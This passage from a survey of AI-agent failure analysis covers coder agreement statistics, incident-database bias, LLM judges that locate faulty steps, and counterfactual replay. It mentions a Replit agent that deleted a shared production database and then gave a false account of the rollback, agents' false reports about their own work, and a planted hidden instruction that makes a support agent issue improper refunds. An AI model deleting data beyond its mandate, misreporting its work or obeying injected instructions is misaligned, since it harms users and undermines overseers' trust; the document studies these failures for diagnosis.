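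Wang and colleagues' label, "insufficient control", is the easiest to defend. It means that the user could not easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent. Lemkin, Replit and the model's developer could all accept this description while disagreeing about why the interaction between the user and the agent broke down.

### Cohen's kappa

A common test of a coding scheme is to have two people label the same incidents separately and compare the results. Raw agreement, the percentage of incidents that received the same label, can flatter the coders, because two people choosing labels at random would sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

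κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level.

Suppose coders A and B each label 100 incidents as either a model limit or an oversight breakdown:

| | Both say model | Only A says model | Only B says model | Both say oversight | Raw agreement | Kappa |
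|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes evenly mixed | 40 | 10 | 5 | 45 | 85% | 0.70 |
| Mostly model limits | 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 85% | 0.32 |

In the first row, A says "model" 50 times and B says it 45 times. By chance they would agree on 0.50 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.55 = 50% of incidents, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70. In the second row, both say "model" so often that they would agree on 78% of incidents by chance, and kappa falls to 0.32.

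Some researchers regard this drop as a defect of kappa, since the coders agree just as often in both rows. But the low value also reflects how poor the second row's labels would be for studying oversight breakdowns. Despite the 85% agreement, at least one coder saw a breakdown in 20 incidents, and both saw one in only 5 of those.

### Agreement about symptoms and causes

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct comparison. The team collected 20,574 sessions of developers working with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which the developer objected to something the agent had done. For each episode, GPT-5.4 labelled the symptom (what went wrong), the cause (why), the damage and how the problem ended. Two researchers independently labelled a random sample of 100 episodes.

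The two researchers agreed on the symptom in 79% of the sample and on the cause in 65%. These percentages don't correct for chance agreement. Kappa does, but Tang and colleagues chose not to report it because some labels are far more common than others, which can lower kappa even when coders mostly agree. As a rough estimate, if each episode had one label and the researchers used each label as often as GPT-5.4 did, kappa would be about 0.74 for symptoms and 0.55 for causes, a wider gap than in the raw percentages.

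The cause labels explain less than their names suggest. The codebook describes the most common one, "instruction-following failure" (36.49% of episodes), as a residual category for cases where the agent received a clear instruction and did not follow it. GPT-5.4 gave this cause to 73.68% of the episodes whose symptom was that the agent had broken a developer's explicit rule, and in those episodes it does little more than restate the symptom. It does not show whether the model lost the instruction in a long conversation or gave finishing the task a higher priority, which was the open question about Replit's agent.

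GPT-5.4 labelled another 26.85% of episodes "cannot determine". Together, the two labels cover roughly six in ten episodes, so only a minority were given a specific cause. The "cannot determine" share was higher for faulty code (49.50%) and for the agent's false reports about its own work (48.17%). Both kinds of failure often depend on files or test results that do not appear in the conversation. The Replit agent's false statement about the rollback is of the second kind, so a fuller transcript of Lemkin's chat might still not have explained it.

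Wang and colleagues report higher agreement. Two of them independently coded 139 of the 695 incidents. Across the 12 kinds of breakdown, their kappa ranged from 0.74, for whether the agent's behaviour had drifted over repeated use, to 0.93, for whether users misunderstood what the agent was or what role it had. Their kappa was 0.95 for whether the agent was working with low or high autonomy. Their codebook required observable evidence from the source reports and excluded guesses about intentions or mental states.

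The contrast with the cause labels fits the idea that people agree more easily about what happened than about why. But it is weaker evidence than the comparison within Tang and colleagues' study, because the two teams gave their coders different tasks. Wang and colleagues measured agreement on one yes-or-no question at a time, while Tang and colleagues counted a match only if both coders chose exactly the same label or combination of labels, which is harder. Hoffmann's brief gives no agreement figure for the six mechanisms, so we don't know whether a second coder would also have found 89 AI failures.

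### Why agreement is not accuracy

Two coders can agree perfectly and both be wrong, for example when they rely on the same misleading article. A news story about Replit might have quoted the agent's statement that it "panicked" and left out the shared database. Two careful coders who read only that story would both have recorded a fault in the model. Their kappa would be 1, and someone would have to check the story against primary sources to find the error.

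Shared assumptions have the same effect. Wang and colleagues' two coders had developed the categories themselves, rewriting and testing them over more than sixteen rounds. This is a good way to produce clear definitions, but it means the kappa measures how well two people who wrote the rules together can apply them. Newcomers who had only the written codebook might agree less. The researchers who labelled Tang and colleagues' sample had also developed its symptom and cause categories.

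Pittaras and McGregor planned to show new coders the labels that others had already assigned, so that they would consider an incident from several points of view. This could improve individual labels, but it would also make agreement between coders less informative, because a coder who has seen earlier labels no longer judges the incident independently.

Broad categories can also produce agreement. Ezell and colleagues discuss the Korean chatbot Luda, which made offensive remarks about minorities. The AI Incident Database attributed the failure to "distributional bias", but an investigator with inside information might find a more precise cause, such as instructions that led human raters to reward biased answers. Coders could agree on the broad label every time and still not know whether to change the training data or the instructions. Ezell and colleagues also cite two accidents involving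 the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after a misread stop sign. A coarse scheme could record the same harm and the same technical cause for both.

Small samples also make agreement scores less reliable. Two coders who disagree on one incident in ten have a 12% chance of agreeing on 20 incidents in a row, so a perfect score on such a sample is weak evidence that the scheme is reliable. Even the 139 incidents that Wang and colleagues double-coded probably included only about eight cases of their rarest category, in which users could not see what the agent was doing. The kappa of 0.85 for that category would change noticeably if one coder had coded one or two of those cases differently.

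### Which incidents reach the databases

Even perfectly accurate labels would describe only recorded incidents. The AI Incident Database depends on journalism, and Hoffmann warns that it over-represents events that attract attention or fit a current debate. An unfair scheduling tool, for example, is less likely to be reported than misuse of generative AI, which has had a great deal of coverage. Wang and colleagues add that the public record probably favours severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language reporting, and rarely includes failures that a company caught internally.

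The two databases overlap little. Wang and colleagues found 20 incidents with the word "agent" in the title in AIAAIC and 16 in the AI Incident Database, but only 6 in both. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate animal populations. If the editors of each database had picked incidents independently from the same pool, the pool would contain about 20 × 16 / 6 ≈ 53 incidents, of which the two databases together hold 30. The true number is probably higher, because editors who follow the same news tend to pick the same stories, and incidents that no journalist covered had almost no chance of entering either database.

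Researchers also miss incidents when they search the databases. Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records their search had left out and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed nearly 230 incidents, about a quarter of those that qualified. All 23 fitted the existing categories, which suggests that the list of categories was fairly complete, although the counts were too low.

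Selection also distorts comparisons between causes. When a reviewer stops an agent from deleting a database, journalists usually have nothing to report. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses in principle, but it can include only those that become public. Its records will therefore contain many cases in which oversight failed and few in which it worked, so nobody can use them to calculate how often reviewers succeed. Even in a recorded incident, an oversight failure can be hard to see because outsiders may not know that the company had a reviewer.

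Totals also depend on what counts as one incident. Hoffmann notes that some records cover a single event, while others cover a news story that combines several. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether to count a failure once or many times when it recurs across many deployments of one model. Counting it once makes model limits look rarer than they are for the people affected, but counting every occurrence could let a single widely used model dominate the totals.

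According to Wang and colleagues, neither database records how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm, whether there was an approval step, or whether anyone could undo the result. Without these details, a coder can often say that an agent did something harmful but cannot judge whether a supervisor had a real chance to prevent it.

Company logs avoid the bias of the press but introduce other biases. Tang and colleagues studied developers who had made their sessions public, and counted a failure only if the developer complained about it in the conversation. Developers are likely to complain when an agent ignores an explicit instruction, but a small coding error that they fix without comment isn't counted. This may partly explain why broken rules were the most common symptom, at 38.33% of episodes. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative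 AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents, so a company's internal records also depend partly on people noticing and reporting problems.

### Language models as coders

Pittaras and McGregor's coders needed 20 to 30 minutes to code an incident while they were still creating labels, but could do it in about 3 to 5 minutes when suitable labels existed. With language models, researchers can code whole databases and recode them whenever a scheme changes.

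In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to apply the MIT taxonomies to the full AI Incident Database. The model first summarised each incident and assigned its categories, including entity, intent and timing. In a separate step, it rated the severity of each harm using only the structured facts, because commentary in the original articles had caused errors in some cases. It also wrote a short justification for every decision so that people could trace errors.

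Spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and a few differed by much more. Mylius attributes some of the larger differences to sparse or inconsistent reports, and advises readers to treat trends in the data as illustrative until further validation. Mylius gives no error rate for the causal labels. Sidhu and colleagues write that nobody has applied any one scheme to the whole database. This conflicts with Mylius's account, unless they were counting only the labels shown in the database itself, or were including incidents added since Mylius's analysis.

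Tang and colleagues tested their language model more thoroughly. The two researchers labelled their 100 episodes separately, then discussed their disagreements and settled on a final set of answers. GPT-5.4 matched those answers on symptoms in 84% of cases and on causes in 72%. These figures, which Tang and colleagues call accuracy, measure agreement with two people who had read the same logs, and nobody reran the sessions to find out what had caused the failures.

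Changing the model or the prompt changed many of the cause labels. When Claude Opus 4.8 labelled the same episodes, it agreed with GPT-5.4 on the cause in 60% of cases, while the two humans agreed in 65%. When GPT-5.4 labelled each aspect of an episode in a separate prompt instead of all at once, only 61% of its cause labels stayed the same. Tang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in the judgment itself. The results support this, since humans and models had trouble with the same question, and a better coder could not recover evidence missing from the log.

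Tang and colleagues argue that isolated errors are unlikely to affect their overall percentages much. That holds if the errors cancel out, but a language model may err consistently in one direction. GPT-5.4 classified 90.50% of all episodes as causing only wasted effort and lost trust. If both researchers had used that category for about 90% of their sample, they would have agreed on the severity of the damage at least 80% of the time. They agreed 71% of the time, so at least one of them probably chose other levels of damage more often than GPT-5.4 did.

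The clearest evidence of bias comes from an earlier stage of the same study. GPT-5.4 first proposed 29,896 episodes in which an agent had supposedly failed its user, then rejected 46% of them in a second pass. In 42% of the rejected episodes, the first pass had mostly flagged the agent for something the developer had not visibly objected to. In the other 58%, it had flagged the agent without enough evidence of what happened. The most common mistake was to report a task as not done when the agent might have done it outside the recorded conversation.

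## Can an AI judge find the faulty step by reading the log?

People who classify incidents from news reports or conversations often lack the evidence to say why an agent failed. A company that runs its own agents has the full trace and can ask the narrower question of which step went wrong. Traces can be too long to read by hand, so researchers have a language model, called a judge, read them and name the faulty step. They call this task failure attribution.

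### What counts as the faulty step

Most of this work follows a definition from Who&When, a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) that Zhang, Yin and colleagues published in 2025. It covers multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents with different roles pass work to one another. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, state the definition formally. Take a failed run, replace the action at step t with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the system continue from there. If the new run succeeds, step t is a "decisive error". The root cause is the earliest one:

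t* = min { t : correcting step t turns the failure into a success }

The judge has to name t* and the agent that acted at that step, which means applying the but-for test to every step and choosing the earliest that passes. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) points out that a judge that only reads the log must imagine the corrected run. Other methods execute that run.

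The decisive error need not be the first one a reader notices. In this invented run, a shop owner asks a team of agents for the total value of orders placed in March:

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Requests "the March orders" without saying which date counts |
| 2 | Data agent | Selects the orders shipped in March |
| 3 | Analyst | Runs a script, which crashes |
| 4 | Analyst | Repairs the script and adds up the orders |
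| 5 | Reviewer | Checks the addition and approves it |
| 6 | Writer | Reports the wrong total |

The crash at step 3 is the first visible error, but the analyst repaired it and it did no harm. Step 2 looks like ordinary work, but selecting the right orders there would have led to the right total. So would a clearer request at step 1 or a more thorough check at step 5. Under the Who&When definition, the root cause is step 1 if the planner's vague request counts as an error, and step 2 if it doesn't.

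*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, and treats a mistake as recoverable while a later agent still has the job of catching it. By that rule, the reviewer at step 5 is responsible. Two judges using different rules could therefore understand this run equally well and name different agents.

### How often judges are right

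Who&When contains 184 failed runs and records only what the agents wrote, not what they were given to read. The paper that introduced it tests three kinds of judge: one that reads the whole log at once, one that goes through it step by step, and one that repeatedly halves the log to find the faulty step.

Chen and colleagues built a newer benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failures with full traces. The failures come from two multi-agent systems, Captain-Agent and Magentic-One, and from SWE-Agent, a single programming agent whose planning and tool use count as separate components. The most accurate judge that used only the trace was an agent that could look up parts of it as needed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o were among the stronger models tested, and all three are now old.

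*Who&When Pro*, from July 2026, is much larger. It replayed successful runs exactly up to a chosen step, injected one error into each and let them continue. This produced 12,326 labelled failures that nobody had to diagnose, because the location of each error was already known. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested three models on 311 of these failures, all from ALFAgent, an agent that plays text-based games. Each run has 30 steps, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time.

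| Test | Judge | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, as cited by Chen and colleagues | Reads the whole log at once | 51.1–54.3% | 12.5–13.5% |
| TraceElephant | Looks up parts of the full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| *Who&When Pro*, ALFAgent runs | GPT-4.1 | – | 58.8% |
| *Who&When Pro*, ALFAgent runs | Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 57.2% |
| *Who&When Pro*, ALFAgent runs | o3 | – | 56.3% |

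The table shows that judges find the responsible agent much more often than the exact step, and that even recent models miss many faulty steps. The rows differ in their runs, evidence and labelling rules, so the table doesn't measure progress between models.

Errors early in a run are especially hard for AI judges to find. For Magentic-One, Chen and colleagues report that judges located 52% of the faulty steps in the latest third, 19% in the middle third and 8% in the earliest third. They suggest that a late failure tends to leave a crash or a contradiction nearby, while a bad plan may look reasonable until much later. Failures in this system are also concentrated in the early steps, where judges are least accurate.

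### Seeing inputs as well as outputs

A log of outputs contains what each agent wrote, but not the instructions and earlier messages it received. In the invented run, such a log would not show whether the software had passed the owner's full request to the data agent. If the software had cut off the words "placed in", the fault would lie in the surrounding system.

When Chen and colleagues hid the inputs and the system description from their best trace-reading judge, its accuracy at identifying the faulty agent fell from 66% to 54%, and its accuracy at identifying the faulty step fell from 30% to 17%. They estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from the outputs alone. Some of the low scores of 2025 therefore reflect missing evidence. But even with full traces, the judge named the wrong step about 70% of the time, so better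 logging would only partly solve the problem.

These results also depend on giving the judge the correct outcome. Without it, the judge identified the right agent in 59.1% of cases and the right step in 26.1%. A company investigating a customer's complaint may know that an answer was wrong without knowing the right one.

### Three ways to improve the judge

One approach is to train a model for attribution. *AgenTracer* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on failures labelled through replay and injected faults. On Who&When, it outperformed much larger general models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, by up to 18.18%. Its feedback also improved two multi-agent systems, MetaGPT and MaAS, by 4.8–14.2%. Improved performance is a more practical test than agreement with labels, but feedback can help an agent do better without identifying the true cause of its earlier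 failure.

Another approach turns the log into a graph of which steps depend on which. In the invented run, the final total depends on the analyst's sum, which depends on the data agent's selection, which depends on the planner's request. The total doesn't depend on the crashed script, so a judge that works backwards from the total would never reach step 3. CHIEF, a method that Jin and colleagues describe, builds a layered causal graph from the log and traces the failure back through it. *DeFA* (2026) combines links that follow from the order of messages and tool calls with links inferred from their meaning. When its diagnoses replaced the standard feedback in Trace2Skill, a method for teaching agents skills from past runs, results improved by 6–15 percentage points. The inferred links are the weak point, because if the log doesn't record what an agent read, a link from one message to the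 next may only mean that one came later.

ReCast, a method by Jin and colleagues, looks for the faulty step in a language model's hidden states instead of asking for a written diagnosis. The model reads the log, and the program extracts its hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent each step inside the model. The raw hidden states hardly separate the root cause from the steps around it, so Jin and colleagues select the layers of the model that separate them best and calculate how far each step departs from the average step in successful runs. A smaller network, trained on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs, then ranks the steps. The accuracy of its top choice exceeded that of the strongest competing method by 5.65 percentage points on the automatically assembled systems in Who&When and by 9.19 points on the hand-built ones. The hidden states come from the model that reads the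 log, so an investigator doesn't need access to the internals of the agent that failed.

### Injected errors are easier to spot

Xu and Gao tested whether a program could find the faulty steps in Who&When Pro without understanding the runs. They trained a classifier that scores the words of each step separately, without comparing steps. Given only the agent's reasoning at each step, it found the injected error in 100% of the ALFAgent runs and 95.2% of the runs from smolagents, another system in the benchmark. For example, it picked out an agent's false claim that a book was ready to be placed, although only an earlier step, which the classifier did not see, shows that the agent had not found the book.

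In 310 of the 311 ALFAgent runs, the agent's recorded reasoning stopped at the injected error, so a judge could be right 99.7% of the time by choosing the last step with any reasoning. Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps to see which judges had relied on this shortcut. General models lost at most 9 points, while judges fine-tuned on the benchmark's own labels, which had scored 99.7–100%, lost between 31 and 99 points.

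If the errors in a trained judge's training and test data were injected in the same way, a near-perfect score is therefore poor evidence that the judge can diagnose failures. That similarity doesn't explain the gains of AgenTracer and ReCast on Who&When, where the failures arose naturally.

The AFTraj benchmark includes both injected and natural failures, so results on the two can be compared directly. On 108 injected failures, a classifier that reads only the current turn was right in 65.7% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 48.1%. On 55 natural failures, the classifier was right in 20.0% and GPT-4.1 in 54.5%. Both scored 50.3% overall, so the total hides this difference. The tasks also differed, since all the coding failures were injected and most of the natural failures came from other kinds of agent work. When Xu and Gao looked only at that other work, the gap between the classifier's accuracy on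 injected and natural failures shrank from 45.7 points to 12.5, and the sample was too small to rule out chance.

The number of labels can also be misleading, because ten errors injected into copies of one run provide less evidence about a judge than ten unrelated failures would. *CatchBench* (2026) leaves out Who&When Pro partly because its documentation doesn't identify which failures started from the same successful run.

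### Several steps can be right

People must label natural failures, and experts often disagree. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 logs and differed in up to about 60% of cases. Some disagreements came from different ideas of how the task should have gone. An analyst who expects an agent to search the web first will fault a run that begins with code, while another will accept it.

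For TraceElephant, the annotators' initial agreement was 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion, so each of those cases has a single label even though more than one answer may have been defensible.

According to In and colleagues, models look bad at attribution mainly because benchmarks accept a single answer. When they sampled a model several times, its answers covered many of the steps that different experts had chosen, and its reasons were close to the experts' own. This makes repeated sampling a sensible way to collect hypotheses. But accepting more steps as correct makes a lucky guess more likely, and a developer with five plausible steps must still find out which ones mattered.

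Current judges disagree with one another even more. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), three judges from different model families named the same step in only 3 of 57 runs. Judges based on GPT-6 answered "no mistake" for 1 of 47 failed runs, but they also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful ones. Some of those reports may have been accurate, because a successful run can contain a harmless error, like the crashed script above. But this also means that a judge can find a real error in a failed run without finding what caused the failure. Continuing the runs from different points showed no drop in the chance of success at 5 of the 10 steps that a person had labelled as faulty, or at 9 of the 12 that a model had labelled.

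Some failures may have no decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) applies a strict test to simulated customer-service tasks in which success depends on the final state of a database. A step is decisive if, once it is taken, the correct actions can no longer produce the required state. Only 39 of 257 failures had such a step. In most of the others, the agent could still have succeeded but never did what was needed.

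### Causes that are not on the list

Nearly all these benchmarks require the judge to choose among the system's own agents or steps. Jin and colleagues say they consider only model actions, and TraceElephant's candidates are the system's functional components. A "reviewer" in such a system is another program. The judge cannot blame the person who wrote the request or the person who should have checked the result, so even a perfect score would only show that it can assign blame among the system's own parts.

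Attribution can also overlook the surrounding system. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 26 of the 58 hand-built runs in Who&When crashed when the model provider's content filter rejected a request. In 25 of them, the experiment's software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The benchmark's labels still attribute the failure to an agent in all 25, and in 21 of those cases it isn't the agent whose request was rejected. An agent may have made a decisive mistake before the crash, but the crash ended any chance of recovery. Hu, Shukla and Huang describe a related problem with tests of coding agents in *Verifying the Verifiers*, where an ambiguous task, an unreliable test or a broken environment can look like a failure of the agent.

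In the Replit case, a judge with the full trace could probably have found the command that deleted the database, and perhaps the empty query results that the agent misread. But before the run began, the database was already shared, no approval was required, and Lemkin had decided to use live data. Naming the agent's command would count as correct on these benchmarks, but it would misattribute the failure because it leaves out those other causes.

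*CARE* (2026) sets out a broader procedure for investigating failures of customer-service agents in commercial use. Investigators collect the trace, the prompts, written procedures and tool definitions in use at the time, and any recent changes to them. They can also record a failure as "multi-cause or unknown", so that developers don't retrain a model to work around a broken tool.

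## Can replaying a run show what caused the failure?

In counterfactual replay, an investigator reruns the recorded failure with one factor changed, rather than imagining how a corrected run would have gone. This requires the trace, a copy of the environment and access to the model that failed, so the method mainly suits companies that run their own agents. Outsiders usually have to reconstruct an incident from reports.

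### How a replay works

An investigator who suspects a particular step would proceed as follows:

1. Restore the situation just before that step, including the files and databases the agent could change and the messages it had seen.
2. Change one thing, such as the agent's action, a tool's result, an instruction, or part of the history shown to the agent.
3. Let the same agent continue on its own to the end, and repeat this many times from the same point.
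4. Run the same number of continuations from that point without the change.
5. Compare how often the two groups fail.

Take the invented team of agents that added up the wrong orders for March. The data agent selected orders by shipping date at step 2, so the investigator restores the run to just before that step and continues it 40 times:

| Action at step 2 | Right total | Wrong total |
|---|---|---|
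| Select orders placed in March (corrected) | 16 | 4 |
| Select orders shipped in March (original) | 6 | 14 |

The correction raises the success rate from 30% to 80%, a difference of 50 percentage points. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is

0.50 ± 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 20) = 0.50 ± 0.27,

or 23 to 77 points. The correction almost certainly helped, but 40 runs don't show precisely how much. With 100 continuations in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to 38 to 62 points.

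The unchanged runs are needed for comparison because some of them also succeed, in this case when the reviewer happens to notice the mistake. An investigator who replayed the run only once, with the correction, and got the right total could not tell whether the correction or chance produced it.

Real agents are at least this unpredictable. Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, studied 536 failures of three multi-agent systems on web tasks. They set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, to 0, so that it should always choose the most likely next word. Even so, rerunning a task from the beginning reproduced the same failure only 68% of the time. They also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed.

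A rerun can also succeed without fixing anything. In one task, the agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. They didn't find the weather records in either run, but in the rerun they guessed 30% from general knowledge, which was scored as correct.

Starting again can work better than repairing the part of a program suspected of causing a failure. In code repair experiments, *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (2026) compared rewriting the suspected part with rewriting a random part of the same size. With the more informative tests, the first worked in 4.3% of attempts and the second in 1.1%, but a fresh attempt with no diagnosis worked better than either. A developer who only wants working code might therefore do best to ignore the diagnosis. The comparison with a random part is still necessary for an investigator who wants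 to know the cause.

Researchers use safeguards against lucky reruns. In *VERSE* (2026), a repair counts only if a second replay also succeeds. If unchanged runs succeed 30% of the time, this lowers a useless repair's chance of passing from 30% to 9%. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), which tests a game-playing agent, describes a stronger design that compares ten continuations with the fix to ten without it, all from one restored point and with equal token budgets. The researchers also wrote down their thresholds before each round so they could not adjust them to suit the results.

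### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's Causal Agent Replay treats a run as a causal model like Halpern and Pearl's, with chance added. At step k the agent is in state sₖ, which consists of its instructions, its tools and all the messages so far. It draws an action aₖ from the model's probabilities, written aₖ ~ π(· | sₖ), and the environment returns an observation oₖ. At the end of the run, a function chosen by the investigator scores the outcome. The tool offers five interventions, which suit different suspicions:

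| Intervention | What changes at step k | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | The agent makes the same decision again | Whether the outcome depended on chance at this step |
| Action | The investigator chooses the action | Whether a different choice would have prevented the harm |
| Observation | The investigator replaces a tool's result | Whether bad data or a faulty tool contributed |
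| Context | The investigator edits the history | Whether a request or instruction contributed |
| Policy | A different model takes over | Whether the failure was specific to the original model |

Shah mainly uses resampling to locate the cause. The difficulty is that changing an early step also redraws every later one. Suppose a customer's message contains hidden instructions to issue a full refund, and the agent follows them in 40% of runs. Looking up the order has no influence on this decision, and once the agent has decided, it always carries the decision out. Starting from a run that ended in an improper refund, resampling would give these results:

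| Step resampled | Runs that end in an improper refund |
|---|---|
| Look up the order | 40% |
| Decide whether to refund | 40% |
| Issue the refund | 100% |
| Write a confirmation | 100% |

The lookup appears to matter as much as the decision, but only because resampling it makes the agent decide again. Shah solves this with a "point-of-commitment" rule, which defines the cause as the latest step where resampling has an effect whose confidence interval excludes zero. In this example that is the decision, since resampling the refund itself changes nothing.

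The rule finds the last chance to rescue a run, which may come long after the original mistake. In the March example, resampling the reviewer at step 5 would sometimes lead to the right total, so the rule could attribute the failure to the reviewer. Under the Who&When definition, the root cause is step 1 or 2. The result can also depend on the number of continuations, because a small effect at a late step may become statistically clear only with more of them.

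Resampling can also miss a mistake that the model makes every time it reaches a certain step. The new decision repeats the old one, so the step appears harmless. An investigator who suspects a consistent limitation in the model needs to force a different action at that step or substitute another model.

Shah validated the method only on two artificial causal models with known answers. In one, the middle of three steps determined the outcome, and the method identified it. In the other, the run failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. Using Shapley values to divide the effect among the steps gave those two 0.44 and 0.45 and the remaining step about 0. The total of 0.909 was close to the calculated value of 0.91. These tests show that the calculations work, but not how often the method finds the cause when a real agent fails. Shah also excludes real tools with side effects, since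 replaying a refund could pay the customer twice, and uses mock tools in the demonstrations.

### How many suspected causes survive a test?

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested suspected causes of failure on real agent runs, mostly from the multi-agent system Magentic-One. The method divides a failed run into attempts, each beginning with a new plan. For each attempt, a language model proposes a cause and writes a correction, either a clearer instruction or a revised plan. The method then restores the run at that point and continues it three times with the correction.

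A suspected cause is "validated" if at least two of the three continuations succeed. It is "refuted" if at least two carry out the correction but the run still fails and makes little progress, and "partially validated" if they make substantial progress. Everything else is "inconclusive". The Magentic-One results were:

| Tasks | Suspected causes | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
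|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |
| Total | 234 | 49 (21%) | 16 (7%) | 46 (20%) | 123 (53%) |

Nearly as many suspected causes were refuted as validated, so a plausible diagnosis from a log was poor evidence until someone tested it. GPT-4o proposed the causes, and a newer model might do better. In one refuted case, GPT-4o attributed the failure to a browsing agent not finding a data file, but the agent had already opened that file, and telling it to open the file again made no difference.

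The inconclusive cases often involved a correction that the agent couldn't carry out. In one, the browsing agent needed to jump to the bottom of an article but had no tool to do it. This was a fault in the surrounding system that better instructions to the agent could not fix. After Ma and colleagues added the tool and improved PDF handling, the method solved three of the inconclusive cases.

DoVer compares corrected runs with the original failure, not with reruns without a correction, so some of the causes it validates may come from runs that succeeded by chance. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restored failed runs at a random step and repeated the agent's own action, and 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. At that rate, a useless correction would pass DoVer's two-out-of-three test about 19% of the time. Magentic-One may recover less often, since Luan and colleagues found that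 up to three fresh attempts rescued only 8.8% of its failures. However, they used a different model and mostly different tasks.

*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that proposes a faulty step, replays the run with a correction written for that diagnosis, and revises the diagnosis based on whether the corrected run succeeds. On four benchmarks, the method located errors more accurately than the other methods that used the same model as auditor. It also has two controls, a placebo and a correction at the wrong step. But Egor Pakhomov and Erik Nijkamp of Salesforce report in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that the corrected runs used a temperature of 0 and the controls used 0.2, so part of any difference in their results could come from the temperature.

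### A successful repair may not be the root cause

Canale and Soulis asked 13 models to diagnose 62 failed runs from a simulation of an online shop's back office. Each model chose one step and one replacement action, and the original agent then continued five times with the replacement and five times with its own action. Replacements from the highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points over the agent's own actions, but no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

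In one of these runs, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. The models proposed several repairs, including these:

| Replacement action | Successes with the replacement | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a better email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up a particular order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
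| Step 42: refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Repairing the run at either step 34 or step 43 helped. Canale and Soulis accept this because their score measures whether a change works, not where the failure began. For example, if an agent skips a policy document at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40, a change at either step can correct the outcome.

The last row shows why a control must start from the same step as the repair. The agent still succeeded in three of five continuations when its original refund at step 42 was kept, probably because it rewrote the email at step 43. Without a control, someone who made a harmless change at step 42 might have credited that change for the 60% success rate.

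Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model. Some failures combine several independent mistakes, so correcting one leaves the others in place. If an investigator tests them one at a time, each may seem to make no difference, as with the two arsonists.

### When a restored copy differs from the original

Replaying a run helps explain an incident only if the restored situation matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who attributes a failure to something in an agent's history should support the claim by restoring the state, changing only that part of the history, and continuing the run. They say that a general method used in place of testing each case should first be checked against such tests. Labeling a finished transcript can't establish whether something caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it.

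In a study using ActBench, a collection of attacks on AI agents, malicious content in responses from online services preceded 84.9% of the unsafe actions analysed, but 84.6% of the tasks had delivered the attack by that route. The high share therefore doesn't show that the route is especially dangerous. After adjustment for the type of attack and the behaviour it sought, the odds ratio comparing this route with the others was 1.15 (95% interval 0.63 to 2.02), so there was no clear difference between the routes.

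They distinguish four ways to change the history:

- Correct the agent's earlier errors in the record.
- Keep the text the same but attribute it to a different source, such as the user instead of the agent.
- Substitute harmless text of the same length, to test whether a long history is itself the problem.
- Insert an error, an outdated value or a summary.

These changes can have large effects. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *The Self-Correction Illusion*, which found that moving the same wrong claim between a model's own reasoning and other sources changed the rate at which the model explicitly corrected it by 23 to 93 percentage points. They also warn that editing only the history can create an impossible situation. For example, if an agent's error has already damaged a database, a corrected history no longer matches the data. To measure the error's full effect, the investigator has to start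 the replay before the error or repair both the history and the database.

Their main experiment tested whether a saved copy of an environment, called a snapshot, really reproduces the original run. They used 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools fail at random, and a fixed script in place of a language model, so that any difference had to come from the environment. They restored byte-identical snapshots and compared the continuations with the live run, which had carried on without interruption:

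| Comparison | Tools fail 5% of the time | Tools fail 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Five restored copies disagree with one another | 0 of 24 states | 0 of 24 states |
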